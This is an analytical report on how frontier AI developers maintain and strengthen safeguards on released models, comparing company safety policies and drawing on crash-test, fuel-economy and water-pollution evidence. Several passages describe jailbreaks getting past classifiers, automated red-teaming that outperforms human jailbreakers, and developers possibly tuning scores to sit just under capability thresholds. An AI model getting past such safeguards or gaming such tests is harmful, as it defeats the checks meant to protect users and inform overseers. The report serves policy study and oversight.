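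A public promise can help turn these motives into work. Safety projects need cooperation from several teams, each with its own product deadlines, and Anthropic publishes dated safety goals partly as a "forcing function" for that cooperation. Promises can also become law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes company safety policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. California can now fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, though this gives developers a reason to promise less.

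A 2024 plan, still on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), describes how a developer can repair a released model. When a monitoring system or an outside researcher finds a jailbreak, engineers start patching the classifier that screens requests and answers. If they can't patch it immediately, they change the model's instructions to reinforce its safety limits. They then retrain the classifier on the new pattern and test it, and people review the difficult cases. The developer can do all this without waiting for a regulator or a court. But the plan is nonbinding, so a customer who wants to know whether such work will continue has to check what Anthropic promises in its current policies.

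### Anthropic's promise not to weaken its safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Its clearest promise about released models covers those that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these, Anthropic "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time", so it can replace a safeguard only with one that is at least as strong. The measures include rewards for people who find jailbreaks, protection against theft of the weights, and filters at least as good as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained to block weapons requests.

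Because attackers improve, the residual risk can rise even if Anthropic maintains the quality of its filters. In its public roadmap, Anthropic promises to maintain the rigor of its protections but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It therefore commits to the quality of its safeguards but not to a limit on how much harm gets past them. It is also unclear whether each improvement raises the minimum Anthropic has promised to maintain, or whether it could later return to the level of its first classifiers.

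The policy's table of dangerous abilities covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. This gap in the promise mattered in June 2026, when Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which led the US government to force the model off the market.

### Risk reports instead of a testing schedule

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report covering all its publicly available models, plus some it uses only internally. For each model, the report gives test results, describes the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. Anthropic must then keep the safeguards as described or report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Anthropic can therefore weaken a safeguard, but outsiders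 should hear about it within months.

The reports have won over at least one skeptic, the blogger thezvi, whose *Anthropic Risk Report* found that the August 2026 report disclosed a lot that Anthropic didn't have to reveal, some of it alarming. Older models may get little attention, though. In one chapter of a report more than 90 pages long, the section on models other than the featured one begins on page 84, and the next section begins on page 85. That may be enough if the older models are much less capable, but it leaves little room for new evidence about them.

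Earlier versions of the policy set a schedule for the tests themselves. Version 1.0 called for comprehensive testing at least every three months. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late and had left out some basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It then extended the interval, calling for new tests once a model had accumulated six months of improvements after its main training, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them.

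Version 3.4 has no such interval. A risk report must include test results for each model, but the policy doesn't require new ones. A report could therefore rely on tests that are a year old, even if better scaffolding has since made the model more capable. Anthropic's concern about rushed tests was reasonable, but a longer interval would also have addressed it.

### The promise to match a better safeguard

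If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard against one of Anthropic's priority risks, and it could add something similar at comparable or lower cost, it also promises to "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard". It won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

This promise is like a voluntary version of Japan's Top Runner program, except that Anthropic decides for itself whether a rival's safeguard is better and how much effort counts as significant. Rivals also keep many details of their safeguards secret to avoid helping attackers, so strong evidence that one is better may be rare. Still, the promise could lead Anthropic to improve a model that has already passed its tests, which few other clauses in these policies would do.

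### OpenAI's recorded reasons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The earlier framework remains the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026).

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI expects "to continuously improve our safeguards over time", but gives no measure or date. If it finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. It will also do a new review if a significant change in how it offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means the old safety reports no longer apply.

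The 2026 framework adds a more useful step. For models covered by the EU AI Act, OpenAI will reassess a model's risk if it has reasonable grounds to think its recorded reasons for accepting that risk no longer hold. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, a change in use that materially increases the risk, and a serious incident.

Suppose OpenAI accepts the risk from a model partly because the model can't order laboratory supplies. A year later, the company connects it to a shopping tool. Anyone who reads the recorded reasons can see that one no longer holds, and OpenAI has to assess the risk again. It might add a safeguard or write a new justification for leaving the model as it is.

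One of OpenAI's grounds for skipping the six-monthly update to a model's report is a plan to release a more capable model within a month. That makes sense if customers switch quickly, but otherwise many people could keep using a model whose report is out of date.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Unlike Anthropic's matching promise, OpenAI's policy on rivals says it may lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a model that is highly dangerous in that way without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

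The marginal-risk argument for this clause is that a strict filter at OpenAI inconveniences legitimate users and stops few attackers if anyone can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But requiring OpenAI to be "more protective" than a rival rules out very little if the rival has no safeguards. Some attackers will also use whatever product they already have and give up if it refuses, which means many more people might misuse ChatGPT than an obscure model with the same abilities.

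OpenAI defines its biological capability threshold against a fixed 2021 baseline, so rivals' releases don't move it. But a rival's release can change how strong the safeguards must be once a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models in their ordinary reviews, without formally invoking the clause.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, called the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but underspecified. It didn't count the framework as much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards mostly don't state how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work.

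OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. The announcement itself described the stronger safeguards for Astra, and it still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement framework among its items dated October 7 to November 9.

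### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version of Google DeepMind's policy, which the company updated in April 2026. DeepMind writes a safety case before releasing a model that reaches one of its capability thresholds. In the February 2025 version, it said it would update the safety case after release and might also update the safeguards. It also warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

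The risk threshold in Meta's February 2025 framework depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out a catastrophic attack. A model wouldn't meet it if another available model would help just as much, so the threshold includes marginal risk. Meta would stop developing a model with critical risk and would not release one with high risk. These rules concentrate effort before release, which suits a company that has often published its models' weights and can't change them afterwards.

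In August 2025, xAI set numerical limits instead. Its models should answer fewer than 5% of restricted requests, such as those about biological weapons, and should be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. Such limits are easy to check, but they set no further target for a model that already answers only 4% of restricted requests. xAI's framework also provides for temporarily shutting down a system in an emergency.

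| Developer and policy date | What it says about released models | How rivals affect the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep weapons safeguards as robust or better; report every 3–6 months | Try to match a better safeguard at similar cost |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Expects to improve safeguards; reassess when the recorded reasons fail | May loosen safeguards if a rival releases without them |
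| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Update the safety case; may update safeguards | Adoption may depend on other developers |
| Meta, February 2025 | Concentrates on decisions before release | Counts only dangers a model uniquely enables |
| xAI, August 2025 | Fixed failure limits; emergency shutdown | Limits don't depend on rivals |

Only Anthropic explicitly promises not to let a safeguard get weaker, and none of the five companies commits to lowering the residual risk of a model already on sale by any stated amount. The companies also don't always keep their procedural promises. Google published its safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available in March 2025, and xAI missed its own deadline for a final framework by about three months.

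### How Anthropic has done on its goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, introduced in February 2026, makes the company's record easier to check. It lists every change, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves the original wording and target dates.

| Goal | First target date | Result as of October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how keeping customer data could improve safeguards | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; no follow-up goal |
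| Start ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Met by April 2 |
| Plan research systems with extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Met |
| Build a way to verify which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met with a prototype |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
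| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | January 1, 2027 | Met October 6, 2026 |

This is a respectable record, although Anthropic wrote the goals and judged the results. It postponed the plan for secure systems so that it could put more effort into a broad security upgrade, which it expected to do more good. It later built prototypes but didn't focus on physical security, which the goal had also mentioned.

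Claude's constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept the document current and assessed its models against it, but tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. The most worrying result is that it retired its goal of routinely checking samples of training data. It stopped because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which could mean that those reviews work well or that the new check was too weak to find problems.

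The red-teaming goal matters most for released models. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks and compared it with people competing for rewards between April and September 2026. The comparison paired each of eight questions with three generations of biological weapons classifiers, giving 24 combinations. The system matched the best human submission in one combination and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions took weeks or months.

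Finding a jailbreak doesn't fix it, and the system's success at finding so many good ones is also evidence that the classifiers have weaknesses. But a developer can now attack every model it still sells whenever somebody invents a new technique. That removes much of the practical objection to frequent testing, at least for jailbreaks. Anthropic could promise to repeat the attack every month and publish the trend, but so far it has removed the goal from the roadmap because the goal is complete.

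Its remaining safeguards goal, due on January 1, 2027, is a system that investigates cyberattacks with little or no human involvement. The system could also protect existing models, since it would look for patterns across many users instead of judging one answer at a time.

### Outside grades and evaluators inside the companies

Two nonprofits have rated the companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index asks a panel of experts to grade each company overall, while SaferAI scores how well it manages risk:

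| Developer | Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

The raters agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead and that no company does well. But both ratings predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. They also mainly judge policies and practices, so a company could raise its score by publishing a better document without changing any model.

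Evaluators who work inside a company can check more than those outside it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

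These evaluators could discover that a filter has become weaker or that a promised test never happened, but they can't order a repair. A company can also stop inviting them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The arrangements are too new to have a track record, so the best early sign that they work would be a company allowing evaluators to publish a critical report in full.

### The pause that Anthropic dropped

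Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a stronger promise. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't build adequate safeguards in time, it would pause. In version 3.0, it turned many of these requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which it hopes to meet but won't follow in every case if other developers don't.

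Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in building highly capable models, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't.

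A small example with invented numbers shows how competition can defeat good intentions. Two developers can each add a filter that costs $10 million a year and brings $30 million in trust and avoided incidents. If only one adds it, customers worth $40 million move to the other because it refuses fewer requests. The first developer's yearly gain or loss is then:

| | Rival adds the filter | Rival doesn't |
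|---|---|---|
| Adds the filter | +$20 million | −$20 million |
| Doesn't add it | +$40 million | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns $20 million more by leaving the filter out. Both therefore leave it out and earn nothing, although each would have earned $20 million if both had added it. If the developer credibly promises to copy the rival's filter soon after it appears, the rival can afford to add one first, because it would lose customers only briefly. A threat like OpenAI's to follow a rival's cuts could also discourage those cuts, because the rival wouldn't keep the customers it gained. But if the threat fails, both companies end up with weaker safeguards.

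The argument is strongest for a pause, which might last months and let competitors catch up. It is much weaker for repairing a model already on sale, since adding a better filter rarely stops a company from training its next model. Anthropic's policy mostly fits this distinction. Its promise to keep weapons safeguards as robust as before doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

Critics doubt that the remaining commitments bind Anthropic to much. The new policy relies on strong arguments for safety, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company both makes these arguments and decides whether they are good enough. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, asks for it. Anthropic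 concedes much of the point, since it thinks third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

Anthropic can also change the rules. It published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and a new version can take effect the day it is published. Some changes added oversight, such as the trustees' power to request a review, while others reduced what the company had to do. In May 2025, eight days before first applying its stronger security standard to a model, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. It said the few employees able to steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but a requirement doesn't bind a developer tightly if the developer can narrow it just before having to meet it.

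On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers cite the dropped pause. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

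The statement is mainly about building more powerful systems, so Anthropic could keep its existing models well protected and still deserve the criticism. GovAI's verdict on the rewrite was mixed. The new policy gives outsiders more information about released models but less assurance that Anthropic will stop when its safeguards are inadequate. For the narrower problem of keeping approved models safe, the risk reports may be more useful than the pause was, if somebody acts on them.

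Both leading companies now ask governments to help make AI safer. Anthropic (2026) proposes legal duties to test the most capable models, use outside evaluators and disclose risks continually. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. The companies have an interest in rules that suit them, but their requests also suggest that they don't expect competition alone to make AI safe enough.

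### What customers and rivals reward

Customers reward safety when they benefit from it. A hospital will pay for a model that doesn't leak patient records or invent a dose. It gains almost nothing from a filter that stops another customer from designing a pathogen, and it may object if the filter blocks its own research. Some of Fable 5's users complained about this kind of refusal after the model returned in July 2026. Market pressure therefore favors fixing common, visible failures over reducing the catastrophic risks that frontier policies mostly address.

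Buyers can compare speed, price and ability more easily than safety. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, businesses that changed models mostly did so for better performance, and few changed supplier. A company that has built its software around one model will probably tolerate a mediocre safeguard rather than rebuild that software.

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in February 2026 shows that developers face pressure both to drop restrictions and to keep them. Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Meanwhile, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Consumers can evidently reward a company for keeping a restriction, at least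 when a public fight makes the restriction easy to understand, but few will ever hear that a developer improved its biological weapons filter.

Rivals sometimes copy one another's safeguards. Anthropic first applied its stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI activated similar ones for ChatGPT agent in July. That might be a race to the top, though both companies' models were reaching dangerous levels of biological ability at about the same time.

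Competition has shortened safety work too. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to check a new OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI published its revised risk framework shortly after such reports, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automated tests explain some of the difference, and quick tests aren't necessarily bad. But outside testers with only a few days will miss some flaws, which the developer will then have to find while customers are using the model.

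Customers could put more pressure on developers if they could see how safeguards change after release. Every three months, a developer might publish how often a fixed amount of automated attack gets past the safeguards of each model it sells, and how many legitimate requests those safeguards refuse. A bank could then write a maximum failure rate into its contract, and a rival with a better rate could advertise it. Anthropic could also tell more easily when its promise to match a better safeguard applied.

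## Whether firms stop improving once they pass: evidence from other industries

Published failure rates would also help settle whether firms keep improving their products after passing a test, which is disputed and matters to all these proposals. If firms do keep improving, a regulator can set an approval threshold and mostly leave them alone. Otherwise, somebody has to raise the threshold, impose a continuing duty or make failures expensive.

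If firms stop improving once they pass, most of their products should only just meet the standard, and anything the test leaves out should lag behind. Firms that keep improving should beat the standard by a wide margin and get better results even in years when no requirement changes. A wide margin alone doesn't prove that a firm is still improving, since it may have reached that level and stopped. The best evidence comes from cars, paper mills and sewage plants.

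### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, crash-tests new cars and grades them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a test in which a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the driver's-side quarter of its front, as if it had clipped a tree. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

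IIHS engineers tested whether passengers had benefited too by running the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings (*Small overlap gap*, 2016). One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, the Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed parts of the car up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door came open.

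The RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. Two others looked symmetrical, but their cabins also crushed much more on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used thicker or different metal only where IIHS tested. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, identify this crushing as the main reason for the lower grades. The remaining three SUVs held up about equally well on both sides.

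IIHS also tested the RAV4 on the passenger's side with an older test, which uses 40% of the car's front, and the car did well. Carmakers sell many models in countries where the driver sits on the right, and testers there run the older test on that side. Only IIHS ran the newer test, and it had not previously run it on the passenger's side, so the RAV4 did not protect its passenger in that crash.

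Seven cars with one crash each is a small sample. Part of the gap also reflects a sensible priority, since every car has a driver and IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them do it sooner. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals may also contribute to the gap by bracing the driver's side.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top award. Results improved quickly:

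| Tests | Vehicles | Good on the passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, research only | 7 small SUVs | 1 |
| October 2017, first ratings | 13 midsize cars | 10 |
| April 2018 | 7 small SUVs | 5 |

The midsize cars in IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) are a poor comparison for SUVs, and some of their airbags seemed designed partly for a test the government was considering. The figure from the trade magazine FenderBender (2018) is more useful because it covers the same vehicle class as the original study. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by March 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both the driver and passenger sides. Carmakers evidently could protect passengers, and mostly did so once a rating depended on it.

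Back seats had the same problem. When IIHS put a dummy in the second row for its older frontal test, only two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating.

### What a good rating leaves undone

When IIHS introduced its side-impact test in 2003, about one model in five earned a good rating. By 2021 almost all did, and IIHS introduced a harder test in which a heavier, faster barrier hits the car with 82% more energy. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) reports that all 20 small SUVs in the first group had good ratings in the old test, but only one earned a good rating in the new one. Nine others were rated acceptable, so some had exceeded the old standard by a fair margin. The results show that a mass-market car could do considerably better than the old test required. They don't show that carmakers had aimed to barely meet the old standard, because a harder test ought to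 produce lower grades anyway.

The extra protection seems to reduce deaths on the road. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* (Teoh and Arbelaez, 2022) compared crash-test measurements with US driver deaths from 2000 to 2016. On most measurements, at least 75% of the vehicles were already within the range for a good rating, yet better results were still associated with fewer deaths. For every 10 cm reduction in how far the pillar between the doors moved inward, the risk of death was 30% lower. The researchers controlled for driver and vehicle characteristics, but cars with stronger pillars may differ in other ways.

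A driver in a car rated good in the frontal test was 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car rated poor, and a driver in a car rated acceptable was 11% less likely. Improving from acceptable to good seems to have added little protection, although IIHS had to count all frontal crashes because federal records don't identify the kind the test simulates.

IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements carmakers made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. IIHS was judging its own program, and it assumed that the share of cars with good ratings would never have risen without the tests. Still, few cars did well when each test began, and nearly all did by the time IIHS updated or dropped it.

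### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan's fuel-economy rules set lower targets for heavier cars, and the targets drop in steps as weight increases. Under the older of two recent sets of rules, the target dropped from 13 km per liter to 10.5 when a car's weight reached 1,520 kg. A manufacturer could therefore get closer to compliance by making a car slightly heavier.

In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (working paper 2014, final version 2018), Ito and Sallee looked for signs of this in government data on all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, covering 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the cars into 10-kg weight bands and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the cut-offs. They treated any excess above the curve at a cut-off as cars that manufacturers had made heavier to get the easier target.

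At 1,520 kg, there were 3.75 times as many cars as the curve predicted. Across the market, manufacturers are estimated to have added weight to about 10% of cars, by an average of 110 kg. When the government introduced new cut-offs in 2009, the clusters moved to them. Customers' tastes can't easily explain this move, since buyers had no reason to start preferring those exact weights.

The government also introduced a subsidy of about $1,000 for most cars that met the new target for their weight. Ito and Sallee followed 675 models from 2008 to 2012 and found that those that gained the subsidy usually beat the target only slightly. Few reached the highest tier, 20% above the target, even though it brought an additional tax break. Most of the cars that qualified had become heavier as well as more efficient. In the smallest class, where the target hardly changed with weight, most qualifying cars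 had become more efficient and slightly lighter.

Manufacturers met a fuel rule partly by making cars heavier, which makes them more dangerous to everyone outside them. A rough calculation by Ito and Sallee suggests that the added weight causes about 100 extra deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

This is strong evidence that firms can target a threshold very precisely when the reward jumps there, but weaker evidence that they stop improving once they pass it. The rules were meant to change fuel economy, not weight, and about 90% of cars showed no sign of added weight. The subsidy results bear more directly on whether firms stop improving, but they cover only four years and only models that stayed on sale throughout.

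### Paper mills that stay far below their limits

US paper mills, by contrast, polluted much less than the law allowed. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied 251 large mills in 28 states over 168 months between 1990 and 2004. Each mill had a legal limit on suspended solids, and nearly all had one on organic waste that uses up the oxygen in a river. On average, the mills released about 30% of the solids and less than 40% of the organic waste that their permits allowed. Only about 1% broke a limit in a typical month.

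Shimshack and Ward found that in the year after a state fined one mill, the others in that state cut their organic waste by about 6% and their solids by about 8%. Mills already far below their limits also made cuts. Even a mill at the 90th percentile of discharges released only 75% of its permitted organic waste, and discharges fell at that level, at the median and at the 25th percentile. These cuts would be unexpected if mills cared only about staying legal.

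States issued only 39 fines in the whole period, and they averaged just $32,700. But a fine shows every mill in the state that the regulator is willing to punish violations.

States don't issue fines at random, and something else might have caused both the fines and the cuts. Shimshack and Ward controlled for plant, season and long-term trends. As a check, they also reassigned the fines to randomly chosen mills, and the effect almost disappeared. The mills reported their own discharges, though employees who lied risked prison. A more serious limitation is that Shimshack and Ward explain why discharges rose and fell, but not why they were so low to begin with. A 6% cut in the year after a fine is also a response to enforcement, not steady improvement without it.

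### Why plants leave a margin

A mill can't control its discharges exactly, because the microorganisms it uses to break down waste work better or worse depending on temperature, acidity and what arrives in the water. About half of the violations for organic waste came from mills whose median discharge was below half their limit.

Suppose a plant's limit is 30 milligrams per liter, its monthly results follow a bell curve, and its manager accepts a 1% chance of exceeding the limit in any month. The manager has to aim for an average of:

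30 − 2.33 × standard deviation

A plant with a standard deviation of 3 can aim for 23, but one with a standard deviation of 6 has to aim for 16, so the less predictable plant ends up cleaner on average.

Shimshack and Ward describe a mill's incentive to cut its average discharge *z* as *P* × *F′*(*z*). *P* is the chance that the regulator punishes a violation. *F*(*z*) is the fine the mill should expect if the regulator punished every violation, and *F′*(*z*) is how quickly that fine rises as *z* rises. The mill keeps cutting until the next cut would cost more than it saves in expected fines. Because discharges vary, even a fairly clean mill has a reason to become cleaner when *P* rises, for example after a neighbor is fined. If discharges never varied, *F′* would be zero everywhere below the limit, and a compliant mill could ignore its neighbor's fine.

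The data partly fit this account. Mills at greater risk of accidentally releasing too much organic waste cut it more after another mill was fined. The risk of an accidental violation explained little of the reduction in solids. Mills seem to have reduced solids partly as a side effect of cutting organic waste, because the same treatment removes both.

Random variation in discharges explains only part of why plants pollute less than their permits allow. *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution* (Horowitz, 2001) studied 764 US plants, mostly for wastewater treatment, from 1992 to 1999. Those with more variable discharges polluted less on average, but the paper predicts that even with no random variation, plants would release only about 60% of what their permits allowed. It attributes this remaining gap mainly to pressure from the local community, and perhaps to managers who couldn't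 tell how far below the limit they were.

*Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?* (Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz, 2006) also found that plants kept pollution further below their permit limits than chance variation in discharges required, though 10% to 25% of plants didn't go beyond their permits at all. Plants in richer communities were less likely to violate, so local pressure may do least for the people with the least influence, but the estimates of these community effects were imprecise.

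These studies explain a margin better than they show whether it grows. Horowitz left out plants whose discharges had changed abruptly, for instance after installing new equipment, to isolate the effect of chance. That was reasonable, but it removed some of the plants most likely to have improved. In addition, towns run many wastewater plants and may respond to their residents more readily than a company would.

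### When firms go further, and whether AI developers would

Random variation leads firms to exceed a standard by a margin only if a bad result has consequences. A mill reports every month, so one bad month can bring a fine. A developer whose model fails a test before release can add a filter and test again, which makes it easier to barely pass. After release, attackers keep trying new jailbreaks, and the developer can't predict which will work. That should encourage a wide margin, but only if someone keeps checking and the developer faces consequences for a failure.

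The likelihood of inspection matters for the same reason, and a margin can shrink when inspections become less likely. Chakraborti's *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution* examined 264 municipal plants in three states from 1990 to 2010, when monitoring of water quality fell by 70%. The affected plants raised their discharges of organic waste by 18% to 39% compared with the others. Like the rise in preventable hospital injuries after states capped malpractice damages, this means that good performance at one time doesn't guarantee good performance later.

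Regulators inspect AI developers much less regularly than paper mills, and the EU hasn't yet fined any developer under its AI rules. The closest equivalent to a fine on a neighboring mill is the US government's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Other developers had reason to strengthen their safeguards afterwards, as the mills did. But unlike the mills, which knew their limits, the developers had to guess what would satisfy the government.

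Firms also have more reason to keep improving a product's safety if buyers can see it, but a label or rating can encourage firms to stop once they earn it. The US Energy Star label tells shoppers that an appliance meets an efficiency requirement. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2018) found that manufacturers cluster their products at that requirement and charge more for those with the label. A shopper who sees only the label can't reward a manufacturer for making a refrigerator much more efficient than required. IIHS gives cars one of four grades instead of a single label, but a carmaker still can't earn a grade above "good".

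AI customers mostly have to rely on the developer's statement that its safeguards against catastrophic misuse are adequate. That statement works like the Energy Star label, except that the developer usually decides for itself whether it qualifies.

The remaining condition is that the test covers the real hazard. A developer might train a filter on weapons requests in English and leave it weak in other languages, or test single questions when an attacker would spread the request over a long conversation. That would be like strengthening only the driver's side of a car. Other safeguards work more like the mills' water treatment, which removes two pollutants at once. For example, a team that watches for suspicious accounts may catch both a would-be poisoner and a would-be hacker. Regulators should expect wider benefits from such safeguards than from a filter built to pass one test.

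For catastrophic misuse, frontier AI looks more like the crash tests than the paper mills, because inspection is irregular, buyers can't see by how much a system passed, and tests cover only part of the danger. Unpredictable attackers make it more like the paper mills, and this could matter a great deal if failures after release regularly led to penalties. This prediction comes from other industries, and AI developers may behave differently, if only because a hosted model costs much less to change than a car.

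### Measuring the margin for AI

Comparing each model's result with the limit it had to meet would test the prediction. Suppose a model must answer fewer than 5% of prohibited requests, as xAI's policy requires. If most models answered between 4% and 5%, developers would appear to be doing only enough to pass. Rates around 1% would suggest that they reduce these answers much further than required.

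The size of the test affects how to read the scores. With 1,000 requests, a developer that wants no more than a 1% chance of failing needs a true rate of about 3.5%. With 100,000 requests, a true rate of about 4.8% gives it the same chance. A developer that scores 3.5% on the small test may therefore only be guarding against failing by chance, while the same score on the large test would suggest that it had some other reason to improve.

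Developers would also have to disclose how many times they ran the test. A model with a true rate of 5.5% should fail. But if its developer can run the 1,000-request test five times, with new requests each time, the model has about a 70% chance of passing at least once.

Ito and Sallee had more than 1,000 versions of cars a year, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Even with several tests per model, a cluster near the line could be a coincidence. Three further measurements would help:

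- An independent tester could run a second test, which developers hadn't seen, on the same danger in other languages or longer conversations. A much worse result there would be the equivalent of the weak passenger's side.
- The tester could repeat both tests every three months while the model remained on sale, using old and new attacks. If resistance improved without any change in the rules, the developer would be continuing past the line.
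- Researchers could compare results before and after a regulator acted against a different developer. If everyone's safeguards improved, as the mills' discharges did, enforcement against one company would be protecting other companies' users too.

The same measurements are needed for capability thresholds, where the incentive is reversed. A model that scores below a threshold avoids stronger safeguards, so a developer may prefer a score just under it. A cluster of scores there would resemble the cluster of Japanese cars at their weight cut-offs, particularly if the models did noticeably better on similar tests that didn't count towards the threshold.

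An outside evaluator should collect these results, because a developer might hide a wide margin to avoid a stricter standard (the ratchet effect) or a narrow one to avoid embarrassment. The evaluator could publish each margin without describing the attacks that worked. It should also record when and why the developer changed a safeguard, since readers can't tell from a better score alone whether the developer made the improvement voluntarily or because a customer or regulator demanded it.

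## What has led developers to make released AI models safer

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have publicly explained some of the changes they made to their safeguards, and outsiders have checked a few of them. The cases from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of what gets a developer to work on a model it has already released, but nobody yet keeps a full record of when and why AI developers change their safeguards.

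### What a developer can still change

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change almost anything about it. The quickest fix is usually to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The developer can also tighten a filter, watch for suspicious patterns of use, check who its customers are, or limit a risky function to some of them. Retraining takes longer and can disturb unrelated behavior. If none of this works, the developer can replace the model with an older or newer version.

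Some kinds of fix help more models than others. One filter can screen the traffic of several models, old and new, whereas retraining a model helps only that model. Some recent filters include a part that reads a model's internal activity, and the developer has to train that part again for each model.

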